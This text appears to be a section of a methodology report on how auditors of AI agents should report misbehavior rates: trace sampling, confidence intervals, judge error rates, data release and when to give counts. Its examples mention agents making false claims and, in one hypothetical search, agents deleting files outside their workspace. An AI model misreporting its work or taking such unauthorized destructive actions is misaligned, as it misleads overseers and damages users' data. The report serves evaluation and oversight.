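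In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's innovation department (ISED) asks for confidence intervals and the extent to which people checked automated judges, but it doesn't cover how transcripts are selected. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, mentions sampling in one requirement, but the word there refers to how a model generates its answers, such as taking the best of five attempts. An evaluator could satisfy that requirement without revealing which traces anybody read.

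### Objections to the standard

Companies may object that traces contain customers' data or trade secrets. The minimum release contains no text from the traces, and coded task names can hide what the tasks were. A single case in a very small group could still point to a particular customer. If so, the auditor can merge groups in the published files while keeping the original inclusion probabilities. But readers who can't see the traces have to trust the judge's labels. Kirgis and colleagues propose redacting traces and giving independent evaluators controlled access, which would let at least some outsiders check the labels.

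Secret test tasks raise a similar problem, because developers could train future models on anything an auditor publishes. ISED warns that withholding a small part of a test set isn't enough, since developers can use the published part to generate similar training data. An auditor can publish the coded rows for every sampled trace but the full text for only a random subset of tasks. If the auditor also reports each task's chance of selection for that subset, outsiders can check the subset's labels and estimate the judge's error rate for the whole sample.

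Storage space is a weak reason not to release the data, since 400 rows take up almost none. Even the full records are often small enough to release. The rollout cards for 1,980 runs of tau-bench take up about 180 megabytes, although those for 1,056 runs of another benchmark take up more than 4 gigabytes. Measuring the judge's errors takes more effort, since a second reader who spends 20 to 30 minutes per trace needs 17 to 25 hours for 50 traces.

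NAAIMES acknowledges that outside evaluators often have limited resources and leaves open what they should prioritize. A small team without time to report everything about a misbehavior rate should prioritize the selection steps, the pool and sample counts for each group, and the number of cases found in each. Readers can do much of the remaining arithmetic themselves. If the team hasn't measured its judge's errors, it can say so in one sentence. It can also draw a simple random sample, which needs no weights or strata and makes the report much shorter.

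The most serious objection to reporting this much detail is that it creates false precision. A weighted rate with a confidence interval looks scientific even if the judge is unreliable and the benchmark's tasks are arbitrary. In the rewritten example, if the readers caught only 80% of the false claims and raised no false alarms, correcting for the missed claims would raise the estimate from 4.4% to 5.5% and the upper limit from 6.9% to 8.6%. The published interval doesn't include this uncertainty. An auditor can add such a calculation and round the headline rate to "about 4%". Leaving out the interval would be worse, because a bare "11%" looks at least as exact as "2.6% to 6.9%".

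Some samples shouldn't be reported with a confidence interval. ISED calls for confidence intervals in almost all evaluations, while AAPOR allows measures of precision for non-probability samples only if researchers describe the underlying statistical model and how they checked its assumptions. AAPOR's rule is better for hand-picked traces because they have no valid standard error.

### When to report a count without a rate

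Sometimes the auditor should report only the number of cases. This is the right choice when reviewers searched for suspicious traces or picked them by hand, when nobody recorded how the sample was chosen, or when the question is whether an agent ever does something. An honest report might be:

> Reviewers searched 10,000 runs for deletion commands, read the 60 most suspicious traces, and found 12 runs in which the agent deleted files outside its workspace. They did not design the search to estimate how often such deletions happen.

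Dividing 12 by 60 would give 20%, which mostly reflects how well the search worked. Dividing 12 by 10,000 is legitimate if the auditor presents the result as a minimum, by saying that at least 0.12% of the runs involved such a deletion.

A count can also be better than a rate after random sampling, if the estimate depends on very few traces. In the earlier example, where five traces represented 600 runs, "one case in the five traces read from this task" is more informative than a weighted rate of 12.4%, at least until someone reads more of that task's traces.

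An auditor who finds no cases of misbehavior can report an upper bound on the rate only if the traces were a random sample. If the traces were hand-picked, the auditor can only describe the search and report that it found nothing.

The audit by Masters and colleagues is a good example of reporting a count without a rate. None of the 50 repositories they examined displayed its failures. They chose the repositories deliberately to cover several categories, so they report the count and describe it as "not a prevalence estimate". If they had drawn the repositories at random, the same count would put the share that display their failures below about 6%, with 95% confidence.
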